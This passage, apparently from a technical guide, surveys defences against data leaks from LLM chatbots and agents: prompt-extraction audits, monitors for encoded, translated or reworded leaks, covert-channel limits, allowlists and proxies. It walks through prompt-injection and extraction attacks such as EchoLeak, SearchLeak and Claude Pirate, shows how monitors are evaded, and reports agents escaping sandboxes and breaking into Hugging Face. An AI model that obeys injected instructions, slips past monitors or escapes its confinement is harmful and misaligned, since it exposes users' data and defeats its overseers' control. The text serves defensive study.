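TPR is the share of rounds with a canary in which the auditor detects it, and FPR is the share of rounds without a canary in which the auditor reports one anyway. If these are 90% and 10%, then ε is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. If the product's maker had claimed ε = 1, the product would be leaking more than claimed, unless the auditor had been unusually lucky.

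Choi and colleagues found that existing defences either leaked the canary completely or made the system's answers much worse. They also found that some defences stopped ordinary prompt-injection attacks but not the researchers' own questions, so an auditor who tried only the ordinary attacks would have approved a system that leaks.

The meaning of a score also depends on the number of rounds. Choi and colleagues used 100 rounds to compare their questions. With that many, an auditor who guesses at random will usually score between 40% and 60%, so a score of 57% is no evidence of a leak. With 1,000 rounds, the range narrows to about 47% to 53%, and a score of 57% would be a good reason to delay the release.

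## Catching leaks that are encoded, translated or reworded

Suppose the retailer's chatbot discloses its 15% discount cap in Base64 (a standard way of writing any data in 64 plain characters), in Portuguese, or one hint at a time. The customer learns the cap in each case, but a search for the original wording finds nothing. Researchers have tested five classes of these transformations.

| Class | What a monitor can do | Where that stops working |
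| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard encodings, such as Base64 and hexadecimal | Decode known formats and search the result | Formats that the monitor does not know |
| Altered characters, such as look-alike letters and invisible characters | Normalise the text before searching | Any change to the words themselves |
| Translation | Compare meanings across languages | Languages the comparison handles badly |
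| Paraphrase | Compare meanings, or test whether the reply depends on the protected text | Short facts, and replies that are supposed to draw on the prompt |
| Release in small pieces | Keep a record of the session and judge it as a whole | Short sessions and users with several accounts |

### Encodings and altered characters

Known encodings are the easiest to catch because decoding restores the exact secret. The monitor looks for long runs of characters that are valid in a known encoding, decodes them and searches the result like any other text. Harmless text that looks like Base64 decodes to gibberish, so this step adds almost no false alarms when the secret is a long random key.

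Patterns written for particular formats miss leaks in any other format. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on replies in which models had disguised credentials. Regular expressions caught none of the "spatial" encodings, which rearrange the characters on the page. Removing spaces and line breaks before searching should undo some of these.

A cruder signal, the share of digits in the reply, did surprisingly well, with an AUC of 0.874 across eight encodings. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random leak higher than a random harmless reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the harmless replies came from general question-and-answer collections. Counting digits would probably work much worse for a shop, whose replies are full of prices and order numbers.

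*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that handles altered characters by deleting invisible ones, replacing look-alikes with ordinary letters and evening out the spacing, then sends the cleaned text on. Sending the cleaned text is risky for a multilingual chatbot, because swapping Cyrillic letters for Latin ones would ruin a reply in Russian, and deleting invisible characters would misspell Persian words that need one of them. The monitor can avoid this damage by searching a cleaned copy and sending the original, but then anything hidden in the original's characters is sent too.

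### The five-word filter in other languages

Jawad and Brunel ran their 59 extraction requests against the five-word filter twice. In the second run, every request also asked for the answer in another language, such as French or Portuguese. The table shows how often a judging model found that the reply gave away the prompt, first without the filter and then with it.

| System prompts | Model | Ordinary requests | Other language requested |
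| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic application prompts | GPT-4.1 mini | 59% → 3% | 59% → 48% |
| Synthetic application prompts | GPT-5 mini | 42% → 18% | 35% → 32% |
| Synthetic application prompts | GPT-4o mini | 27% → 5% | 17% → 11% |
| Machine-written task instructions | GPT-4.1 mini | 42% → 1% | 37% → 29% |
| Machine-written task instructions | GPT-5 mini | 22% → 9% | 25% → 22% |
| Machine-written task instructions | GPT-4o mini | 20% → 1% | 15% → 10% |

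With GPT-4.1 mini and the application prompts, the filter stopped 95% of the ordinary leaks but only 19% of those in the second run. It probably caught that 19% only because some replies kept English phrases or ignored the request for another language.

GPT-5 mini's replies got past the filter fairly often even in English. Jawad and Brunel also counted near-verbatim leaks, in which the reply reproduced more than 90% of the prompt's words in order. Without a filter, 61% of GPT-4.1 mini's replies to the ordinary requests were near-verbatim leaks, compared with 2% of GPT-5 mini's. Yet the judge found that 42% of GPT-5 mini's replies leaked the prompt, so most of its leaks were reworded, even though nobody had asked it to rephrase. If other new models do the same, word matching will become less useful, though two small models from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

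The true leak rates may be higher than the table suggests. The judge counted a leak only if the reply preserved the prompt's full meaning, so a reply that revealed only the discount cap would not have counted.

Jawad and Brunel's own defence held up much better in the second run. It is a protective passage, placed at the end of the system prompt, that another model rewrote repeatedly to reduce leakage. With the application prompts, GPT-5 mini leaked 8% of the time under ordinary requests and 9% when asked to answer in another language. The passage affects whether the model answers, so the language of the answer matters little. Jawad and Brunel warn that it may not work against kinds of attack absent from the tests used to write it.

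### Comparing meanings

To catch a reworded rule, a monitor can compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The monitor flags a reply whose similarity to the protected text exceeds a threshold. Jiang and colleagues tested this method with an embedding model trained mostly on English. When an attacker had an English prompt translated into French, the translation scored as unrelated to the original, so the monitor passed it. A multilingual embedding model would probably do better, but the operator would have to test it in every language the chatbot can write in.

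Embeddings also tend to measure whether two texts share a topic, which is a poor guide to whether one discloses the other. "I'm afraid I can't tell you our maximum discount" is close in meaning to the retailer's instruction about that discount, but doesn't reveal the amount. A long reply that mentions the amount once scores too low, because the rest of the reply dominates the embedding. Comparing each sentence with each instruction helps with long replies, but harmless sentences on the same topic still score high.

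In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, an embedding detector had an AUC of 0.90 on attempts to extract credentials, compared with 0.73 for an exact search. The detector's false-positive rate was 9%, which would mean about 900 false alarms for every 20 real leaks on the chatbot traffic in the first section's example.

An operator can instead have a second language model judge whether a reply discloses a particular rule, much as Jawad and Brunel did to score their tests. A judge can recognise that a refusal discloses nothing, but it adds the cost and delay of another model call to every reply. An attacker may also have influenced the text it judges.

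### PromptKeeper's likelihood test

PromptKeeper, the detector that Jiang and colleagues built, does not compare the reply with the prompt at all. It measures how probable the model considered its own words, and uses this to decide whether the reply looks more like a leak or like the output of a model that never had the prompt. The measure is the mean log-likelihood:

M = (1/n) × Σ log Pr(rᵢ | p, q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

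Here rᵢ is the *i*th of the reply's *n* tokens, *p* is the system prompt and *q* is the user's query. (The paper divides by n − 1, which makes almost no difference.) When a model recites text from its context, each next token tends to be very probable, which brings M close to zero. The test has four steps:

1. Before launch, the operator collects replies that the model wrote without the system prompt, calculates M for each and fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the results.
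2. The operator does the same for replies that reveal the prompt in various languages.
3. For each live reply, the monitor calculates M and divides the height of the leak curve at that point by the height of the clean curve: Λ = g_leak(M) / g_clean(M).
4. If Λ is at least as large as a cutoff *c*, the monitor flags the reply. The operator chooses *c* so that a fixed share of leaks, α, falls below it.

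Suppose that M is normally distributed, with a mean of −0.5 for leaks and −1.0 for clean replies, and a standard deviation of 0.1 for both. If the operator accepts a 5% miss rate (α = 0.05), the monitor flags every reply with M above about −0.66. It flags a reply at −0.6, where the leak curve is about 1,800 times as high as the clean one. It passes a reply at −0.7, even though the leak curve is still 12 times as high there, because that reply falls within the accepted 5%. Since the two curves barely overlap, a smaller α would catch more leaks with almost no extra false alarms.

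Readers who compare PromptKeeper with other detectors need to watch the terminology. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis and looks for evidence against it. For most detectors the null hypothesis is that nothing is wrong, so a false positive is a false alarm. Jiang and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the reply does leak, written I(r; p) > 0, where I is the mutual information between reply and prompt. A "false positive" in their paper is therefore a missed leak. Their setting of α = 0.05 aims for 95% recall and puts no limit on false alarms, and raising α makes the monitor more lenient. (The paper's own footnote adds to the confusion, because it defines a true positive as a detected leak.)

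Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on 79 real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, using two attacks on each. The first used 16 extraction requests, six of which asked for a translation. The second collected 64 replies to ordinary questions about the chatbot and had a separate model reconstruct the prompt from them. The table shows how close the attacker came to the real prompt with Llama 3.1 8B. Scores are out of 100, and BLEU measures shared wording.

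| Defence | Extraction requests: meaning | Extraction requests: BLEU | Ordinary questions: meaning | Ordinary questions: BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.0 | 31.0 | 90.9 | 5.4 |
| Instruction not to reveal the prompt | 90.0 | 31.9 | 89.0 | 4.5 |
| Embedding comparison | 78.7 | 8.1 | 89.1 | 5.0 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 1.2 | 85.0 | 2.4 |
| Model never received the prompt | 73.2 | 0.3 | 83.0 | 1.9 |

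The last row is the practical minimum. On this scale even unrelated texts score above 70 for meaning, so the useful range is much narrower than it looks. PromptKeeper reached the minimum against extraction requests and came fairly close against reconstruction. Results for Mistral 7B were similar, though reconstruction attacks did a little better, scoring 86.8 where the minimum was 83.5. These scores cover the whole system, including the replacement replies it sends after detecting a leak. Jiang and colleagues did not measure the detector's recall and false-positive rate separately, so an operator can't use the scores to estimate the number of alerts.

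The test needs the probability of every token in the reply, which many commercial model services don't supply. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities with a different model but have not tried it. They tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The method should in principle work for larger models, but the two curves may not stay as far apart. If the system prompt changes with each customer, the operator needs new curves for each version, or at least for each template.

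The definition of a leak is also a problem, because any reply that follows the prompt depends on the prompt. Under a strict reading of the null hypothesis, the chatbot leaks whenever it explains the returns policy as instructed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat zero dependence as a reference point, using α to control how much dependence to tolerate. But α applies to the whole reply, so it cannot allow the chatbot to reveal the returns policy while protecting the discount cap.

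*The Model's Tell* (2026) also looks for signs of an extraction attack in the model's behaviour, and tests verbatim and reworded leaks separately. With GLM-5.2, a much more recent model, the paper's detector had an AUC of 0.99 on familiar kinds of attack and 0.97 on the strictest test with unfamiliar ones.

### Looking inside the model

A model has to process a password before it can encode it. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* tests whether a detector can recognise that step from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads and writes. Such a detector runs inside the model, so it is not an output monitor in the usual sense, and only operators who host their own model can use it.

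The detector reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The position matters because a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so the activations at a password early in the context cannot reflect a request that comes later.

To learn what is normal, the detector records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation over 500 harmless prompts. For a new prompt with activations *z*, it calculates roughly this distance for each of the last few layers:

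d = √( Σ (zⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ² )

A small neural network then combines the distances into one score. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the detector had an AUC of 0.998 and a false-positive rate of 1.5%, and it stayed accurate on encodings that were not in its training data. However, the researchers knew where the credentials were in each prompt, and the operator of a live system may not.

Revankar and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier study, looked for activity common to all kinds of disguise. They tested a detector on each of nine ways of disguising text after training it on the other eight. The average AUC was between 0.975 and 1.000, depending on the model. The worst result was 0.762, for paraphrase in story form on Mistral 7B. Rewording is also harder than mechanical encoding for text-based monitors to detect.

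They then tested a version for agents on 126 scenarios, 81 of them attacks. It had an AUC of 0.918, while a weak baseline that checked only how unusual the output text looked had 0.518, hardly better than guessing. In the encoding tests, a classifier that used the same Qwen model to read the finished text scored 0.903, compared with 0.997 for the detector that read the activations. Access to the model's internals helped, but much less than the agent comparison suggests.

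False alarms depended almost entirely on the model. Revankar and colleagues gave three models harmless tasks that involved encoding, such as explaining how Base64 works. The detector flagged none of these tasks on Qwen 7B, 18.8% on Mistral 7B and all of them on Phi-3.5. An operator therefore has to recalibrate the detector after changing models, and may find the new model unsuitable.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* pairs its activation detector with decoy credentials in the context. If there are *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and an attacker extracts one at random, the chance of detection is

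Pr(detect) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the monitor misses a decoy in the output. With one real key, four decoys and β = 1%, the result is about 79%. This assumes that the attacker can't tell the real key from the decoys. If the context labels one of them as the key to the order system, the decoys add almost nothing.

The complete system detected 94% of single-message attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. Without access to activations, which customers of closed models don't have, it detected 71%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%.

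### Keeping a record across a conversation

A search for the whole password never catches an attacker who obtains it one character at a time. The simplest fix is to keep earlier replies and search them together, but this fails if the pieces arrive out of order or in different forms. The third part of *Caught in the Act(ivation)* instead estimates how much each reply reveals and keeps a running total.

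A trained scorer compares how well a reply fits the real secret with how well it fits 16 alternatives. The score is about zero if the reply fits the real secret no better than the alternatives, and at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin flip. The monitor adds up the scores over a conversation, starts removing sensitive text when the total reaches 90% of a set budget, and blocks the reply at 100%. With a budget of 10 bits, reaching the limit takes at least three replies, so the monitor needs other detectors to catch a password leaked in a single reply.

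The researchers wrote 50 test conversations of 20 turns each, with between four and eight small leaks per conversation.

| Detector | Conversations detected |
| --- | --- |
| Exact search | 0% |
| Decoy credentials | 6% |
| Llama Guard (a safety classifier), one turn at a time | 12% |
| Running total, 10-bit budget | 90% |

The running total triggered at turn 9 on average and caused no false blocks. But the test used only 50 conversations, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%, and the conversations came from the people who built the detector. The total is an estimate and can be too low, so a conversation that stays under budget may still have leaked a lot.

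The conversations that the prototype missed leaked near the start and ended before the total reached the budget. A user can also reset the total by starting a new session, unless the operator stores it with the account. The prototype does not check the details that a model passes to its tools. The researchers call this a severe blind spot because agents often use their credentials there.

AdvGuard, the query filter that Nayan and colleagues built, tracks the user's messages. It relies on attackers' tendency to rephrase a request until it works, which produces a chain of similar queries.

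A classifier first checks each new query and blocks obvious extraction attempts. AdvGuard then computes an embedding of the query and links it to the most similar earlier query, if the two are similar enough. Linked queries gradually form groups. AdvGuard adds up the similarities within each group and applies a standard statistical test to find outliers among the totals. Long editing sessions also produce large groups of similar queries, so a small neural network examines how the links in each outlying group are arranged before AdvGuard blocks the session.

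In a test that mixed attacks into WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the classifier alone caught 69% of attack queries and wrongly flagged 18.3% of harmless ones. With the outlier test added, the system caught every attack query and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. The neural network reduced that to 3.2%. But the later stages start only when a group has 30 queries, so a user who succeeds in five attempts faces only the classifier.

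Nayan and colleagues also tested several defences against two automated attacks that revise their queries based on the replies. They used GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The table gives the range over both attacks and all four models.

| Defence | What it examines | Share of prompts recovered word for word | Similarity in meaning (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 74–98% | 0.81–0.99 |
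| Output filter | Wording of replies | 9–33% | 0.33–0.63 |
| PromptKeeper | Token probabilities of replies | 0–3% | 0.01–0.22 |
| AdvGuard | Queries | 1–9% | 0.02–0.25 |

AdvGuard performed nearly as well as PromptKeeper without access to the replies, the prompt or the token probabilities, so it works with a model accessed through another company's API. But it would miss a customer who learns the discount cap by haggling, because nothing in that conversation looks like an extraction attempt.

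Nayan and colleagues excluded attackers who spread their queries over several accounts, and attacks that arrive through documents or tools. They tested only English prompts. They argue that spreading out or rephrasing queries makes an attack slower and more expensive, which is plausible, but they did not measure how much.

### Limits that apply to every monitor

The theory behind these difficulties is older than language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service program. The program's owner must not see the data but must receive a bill. If the program calculates the bill, it can hide some of the data in the exact amount. Lampson did not call the bill a "covert channel" because a bill is meant to carry information. He kept that term for routes that are not meant to carry any, such as the program's effect on the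 computer's load. He also warned that the customer would generally see no sign of the leak.

Sometimes the designer can remove a channel, for instance by letting the customer calculate the bill and the owner accept or reject it. Where that is impossible, Lampson advised reducing the channel's capacity as far as the program's usefulness allows. He assumed that the program might be working for an adversary, which is a stronger assumption than most chatbot operators need but a reasonable one for a model that follows an attacker's hidden instructions.

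If a monitor permits N different replies, each reply can leak at most log₂ N bits, because N replies can stand for no more than N different messages. Over *t* replies, the limit is *t* × log₂ N bits.

If the retailer restricted its chatbot to 16 fixed answers, each answer could carry at most 4 bits. A random 40-character key of letters and digits contains about 238 bits, so leaking it would take at least 60 answers. With free text, the number of possible replies is so large that the limit offers no protection. As Metere notes, *n* characters of Base64 can carry up to 6*n* bits, so 40 characters would be enough for the whole key. The limit also counts only the choice of reply. Timing can carry information too, and even with one permitted reply, choosing whether to send it can carry one bit.

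An attacker can reach the limit only with full control over which reply the model gives and a code that both sides know. Real attacks usually extract less per query. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) tested seven models and found that the number of queries an attack needs is roughly inversely proportional to the information in each reply. Showing users the model's reasoning or token probabilities added about half a bit per query. Operators who need token probabilities for a detector such as PromptKeeper should therefore hide them from users.

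Schroeder de Witt (2026) points out in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a low-capacity leak can still be serious, because the most damaging fact in a record may be a single bit, such as whether somebody has a particular diagnosis. A program that leaks at random would probably reveal something trivial, but a capable agent could choose the most damaging fact, provided that it and the receiver share enough background knowledge to agree on which fact the bit refers to. Limiting capacity to 4 bits per answer therefore makes a key harder to leak but does nothing to protect a diagnosis. The argument is theoretical and the paper includes no experiments, but the yes-or-no leaks that Otroshi Shahreza measured show how much one word can reveal, even without a secret code.

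Schroeder de Witt also cites work showing that capable agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking output so well that no practical monitor would detect them. Those results assume that the sender and receiver share suitable resources, such as a secret key, and that the output contains enough randomness, so they don't apply to a customer who types a question into a chatbot and reads the answer.

Cryptography places another kind of limit on filters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters for harmful content in general. It proves that for any language model, there is another model with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

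The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve, however many computers work on them. The researchers are also free to construct the second model and the measure of harm. The theorem therefore shows that no filter can work for every possible model and every definition of harm, but it does not estimate how often a filter would fail with an ordinary chatbot.

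Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read only the user's prompt, as AdvGuard does. For a specially built model, no filter that runs much faster than the model can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. They admit that the models in their proofs are contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses can become real ones. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that looked like a theoretical edge case until a thief used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

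They also say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A known key in plain text is easy to recognise because the monitor only has to search for it. A disclosed discount cap is harder, since the monitor has to work out what a customer could infer from the reply.

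## Limiting where an agent can send data

Suppose the retailer gives its chatbot two new tools, one that opens web pages to track parcels and one that runs code. To open a page, the application sends a request to a server. The server's owner can read everything in the request, including any customer data the model has added to the address. The customer sees only the chat. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's tool calls can leak data while its visible reply looks clean.

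The monitor can inspect requests as well as replies, but the same encodings and paraphrases will be hard to detect there. Restricting which servers the agent can contact avoids much of this difficulty. Even if the model encodes a password in a format no monitor recognises, it can't send the password to a server the agent can't contact.

The restriction has to cover whichever machine sends the request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstrated attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent connected to a Gmail account. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find private messages and send their contents to an outside site. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the monitoring on a company's own computers might not have recorded it. A company that uses a hosted agent like this depends on the provider's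 controls.

### Removing network access

The strictest control is to give the agent no network access. This suits an agent that edits spreadsheets or summarises files, and it works regardless of who gave the harmful instruction. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The prompt included routine setup steps and an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent sent them in 24 of 25 attempts.

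The employee had typed the instruction, so a detector that looks for instructions from strangers could not have caught it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment can stop such a theft, by blocking the outgoing request and preventing the agent from accessing the credentials file.

Removing network access can also make an agent more convenient to use. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every command and every use of the network. Anthropic then added a sandbox that denies network access by default and lets the agent work freely inside one folder, which cut approval requests by 84%.

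A sandbox is software and can have flaws. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI on a model that spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post results on GitHub, whereas earlier models had given up. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI watched Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, use a Linux flaw to escape its virtual machine and read files on the Mac underneath. Operators therefore need to keep the sandbox patched. Enforcing the network block on a separate machine as well also helps.

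An agent without network access can still leak data by writing a document that contains a link or a remote image. The data leaves when somebody opens the document on a connected computer.

### Allowlists

Most useful agents need some network access. An allowlist restricts that access to a set of permitted destinations. The retailer's parcel tracker, for example, may need only the websites of three delivery companies.

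Lan and colleagues compared an allowlist with written instructions to the model. They built an agent on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, and put a secret in its context. They then asked it to summarise a web page that contained instructions to send the secret to an outside server. Each row of the table covers 30 runs.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request reached the server |
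| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Rule in the system prompt against obeying web pages | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Rule and tags together | 57% | 57% |
| Allowlist of four domains | 100% | 0% |

The agent tried to send data in every run, and the allowlist blocked it each time. A longer test would probably have had the same result, because an allowlist is ordinary software that applies the same rule each time. The test was an easy one, however, since the outside server was plainly not on the list. It shows that an allowlist enforces a rule that the model often ignores, but not how well the list would stop an attacker who looks for a route through a permitted site.

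Lan and colleagues mention several such routes, including legitimate sites that an attacker has taken over and trusted sites that redirect visitors elsewhere. The software that enforces the list should therefore recheck the destination after every redirect. Broad entries are also risky. If the operator permits every subdomain of a hosting service, the list includes sites that strangers have set up there. In the test, the allowlist accepted only exact domain names, which avoids this problem but takes more work to maintain.

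### Proxies that inspect requests

A proxy is a program that receives the agent's requests and either forwards or blocks them. An allowlist checks where a request is going, while a proxy can also check what the request does. For example, it could let the retailer's agent download a parcel's status but block any upload to the same website. The proxy is also a convenient place to attach the credentials that the operator keeps out of the model's context.

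Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt a request to read it. The proxy then handles customer data and passwords in readable form, which makes it as sensitive as the application.

Once the proxy can read a request, it can run the same searches on it that the monitor runs on replies. Splitting the data weakens these searches. When the page's instructions in Lan and colleagues' study told the agent to send the secret in four pieces, the share of runs whose first request contained sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%. The size of the fall is uncertain because the study reports a lower figure for the first three requests than for the first alone, which is impossible under its own definition. The agent also sent nothing more often when it had to split the secret. The proxy can search a session's requests together, as the monitor can with replies, and can limit how many the agent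 sends.

The same study tested two filters that examined the contents of requests. One blocked addresses containing words such as "password" and the other blocked random-looking values. No data reached the outside server with either filter, but these results are hard to interpret because the agent tried to send data in only 23% of the runs with the word filter and in none of the runs with the random-value filter.

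### Links and images that load automatically

Even without a web tool, an agent can leak data through its replies by putting the data in the address of a link or of an image that the user's browser loads automatically.

The simplest defence is to display links as plain text and leave out remote images. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon fixed a leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer making links clickable. The paper also describes an early flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and files. An attacker's email could make Copilot put data from the user's inbox into a link in invisible characters. Researchers found the flaw in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed it that July.

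If the product needs images, the operator can limit which sites the browser loads them from. This is usually done with a content security policy, a set of rules that the website sends with the page. The policy is an allowlist and has the same weaknesses as other allowlists. The operator can avoid some of these weaknesses by storing approved images on its own server and allowing no other source.

These restrictions need to apply wherever people read the agent's text. The software developer Willison (2026) describes a Microsoft agent that could send messages containing remote images. The images loaded when the user opened the message, and their addresses could include links that let an attacker download the user's files without logging in. If the retailer restricted images only in its chat window, its emails would still be unprotected.

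### Human approval

An application can also ask the user for permission before it sends each request. This works if the user reads the question and knows enough to answer it. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But a user who has approved many harmless requests in a row is less likely to notice a harmful one.

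Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often. That may be a reasonable way to supervise programming, where the user can undo a mistake, but it works less well for data leaks, because once the agent has sent the request, interrupting it is too late to stop the leak.

Lan and colleagues add that users usually can't judge whether a request is legitimate if the agent describes it as a routine connection check. The approval window should therefore show the real destination and the exact data, taken directly from the request. The retailer could require approval only for rare and consequential actions, such as emailing a customer's file to a new address, and leave parcel tracking to the allowlist.

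Anthropic now uses a classifier to decide some approvals, as an additional layer inside the sandbox. The classifier wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go further than the user wanted.

### Tracking where data came from

None of the controls described so far checks what led the agent to send a request. Suppose the retailer's agent reads a customer's order, opens a delivery company's web page and then prepares an email containing the customer's address. The same email is legitimate if the customer asked for it, but theft if the agent is following instructions hidden in the web page.

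Lan and colleagues propose marking everything that comes from the web as untrusted and keeping the mark on any tool call that the web text has influenced. The application could then block the call or ask the user about it. This would work even if the application didn't recognise the data being sent as secret. For example, a four-character piece of a password looks harmless, but a call that sends it would still be marked if web text had influenced the call.

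It is hard to determine what influenced the call. In ordinary software, a program can follow a value from one variable to the next. A language model combines everything in its context, and Metere argues that no tracking system can follow data through that process. The cautious solution is to treat every call as untrusted once the agent has read a web page, but an agent that browses would need approval for nearly everything it does afterwards.

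Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, instead compare text at the two ends of the process. Their system sits between the agent and its tools and makes its decisions with fixed rules, without consulting a language model:

1. When the agent reads a file, a web page or a tool's result, AGATE records the source and stores hashes of short pieces of the text.
2. When the agent proposes a tool call, AGATE checks whether the operator or the user has authorised it. An approval covers only the exact details that the user approved, expires after a set time and allows a limited number of uses. If the agent changes the recipient, it needs a new approval.
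3. Separately, AGATE compares the data in the call with the stored pieces, to find out whether material from a protected source is about to cross a boundary.

Under AGATE, permission to use the email tool doesn't include permission to send the customer database by email. A written claim in a document that the manager has approved the transfer has no effect either, because AGATE accepts approvals only from the operator's settings or the application's approval screen.

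In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the data check allowed a call whose contents had been rewritten. The check also denied steps in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Data-origin rules like this seem most useful for data that must stay exact to be worth stealing, such as credentials and account numbers.

### EchoLeak and later incidents

EchoLeak is the best-known test of these controls on a commercial product. The security firm Aim Security found in early 2025 that an outsider could take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email, even if the employee didn't click on anything. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering a later question, it could follow the email's hidden instructions and put internal data into an image address.

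*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes three controls that should have prevented the attack. A classifier for injected instructions missed them because they read like an ordinary business email. A filter removed outside links and images from replies, but recognised only some of the ways to write them. The browser's image allowlist blocked requests to the researchers' server, but the researchers got around it by finding a Microsoft service on the list that would fetch other addresses on request, and so could pass the data on.

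According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Microsoft received a private report of the flaw in January 2025 and fixed it in May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack before then. Microsoft's advisory stated that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

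A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described the same kind of gap in the same product. The attack targeted Copilot's company search and needed one click, on a link to Microsoft's own website. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web code in a reply into plain text, but only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the reply as it streamed, so it had already requested the embedded image by then. The image allowlist failed for the same reason as before, this time through a feature of Microsoft's Bing search engine that fetches images from addresses supplied by users.

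Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical and lists it as not exploited and fully mitigated by Microsoft. Varonis advises operators to check their allowlists for services that fetch URLs on behalf of others, and to sanitize text before the browser displays it. The retailer could check its allowlist in an afternoon if the list is short, but Copilot's image allowlist had dozens of entries, many covering whole families of subdomains.

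### A permitted destination as the way out

In the Copilot cases, a permitted site passed the data on to a forbidden one. Anthropic's agents had a simpler problem, because an attacker could collect data at the permitted site itself.

By October 2025, Claude could run code with internet access, a feature SecurityWeek reports was on by default on certain plans. The default setting, "Package managers only", was meant to let Claude download software. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* points out that the permitted domains also included Anthropic's API, which accepts file uploads from any customer. Hidden instructions in a document could therefore get Claude to upload the user's data to the attacker's Anthropic account.

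Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that this had been a mistake. The weakness was still present in another product, Cowork, the following January. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, reports that the security firm PromptArmor used it to extract files.

Cowork's allowlist had worked as designed, letting the request through because Anthropic's API was on the list. Anthropic could not remove the API from the list because Cowork needs it to function. It added a proxy that checks requests to the API and passes only those carrying the current session's token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The proxy runs beside the agent because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. Embrace The Red had recommended essentially this restriction in October.

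The published accounts describe demonstrations by researchers, and none reports a theft from a real user. Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as permission to use everything available at that domain, which is a useful way to review a list. For example, if the retailer's agent is allowed to contact GitHub to download software, the operator should ask whether it can also publish files there.

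Anthropic also observes that the standard parts of its sandboxes held up in these incidents, while the allowlist proxy it had written itself failed. Operators who can use an established proxy probably should, though they still have to write its rules.

### Agents that got out on their own

In the incident with the clearest harm, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. No outside attacker was involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into a user's account on another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company.

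OpenAI had limited the agents' internet access, and its staff had some warning that the limits were failing. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about agents moving through the network, but the on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue. The network controls failed because the agents found and exploited weaknesses in them. Monitoring did not make up for this because nobody stopped the run.

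OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the safeguards on the company's production systems would have identified the incident as unsafe. The company's planned fixes include network and access protections across its research systems, tighter confinement of running code, regular automated security tests, and better monitoring and alerts. The incident was a break-in rather than the kind of leak an output monitor looks for, and most operators don't ask their agents to hack. Still, it shows that a network block needs testing against the agent itself as well as against outsiders.

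### A monitor for hidden data in permitted traffic

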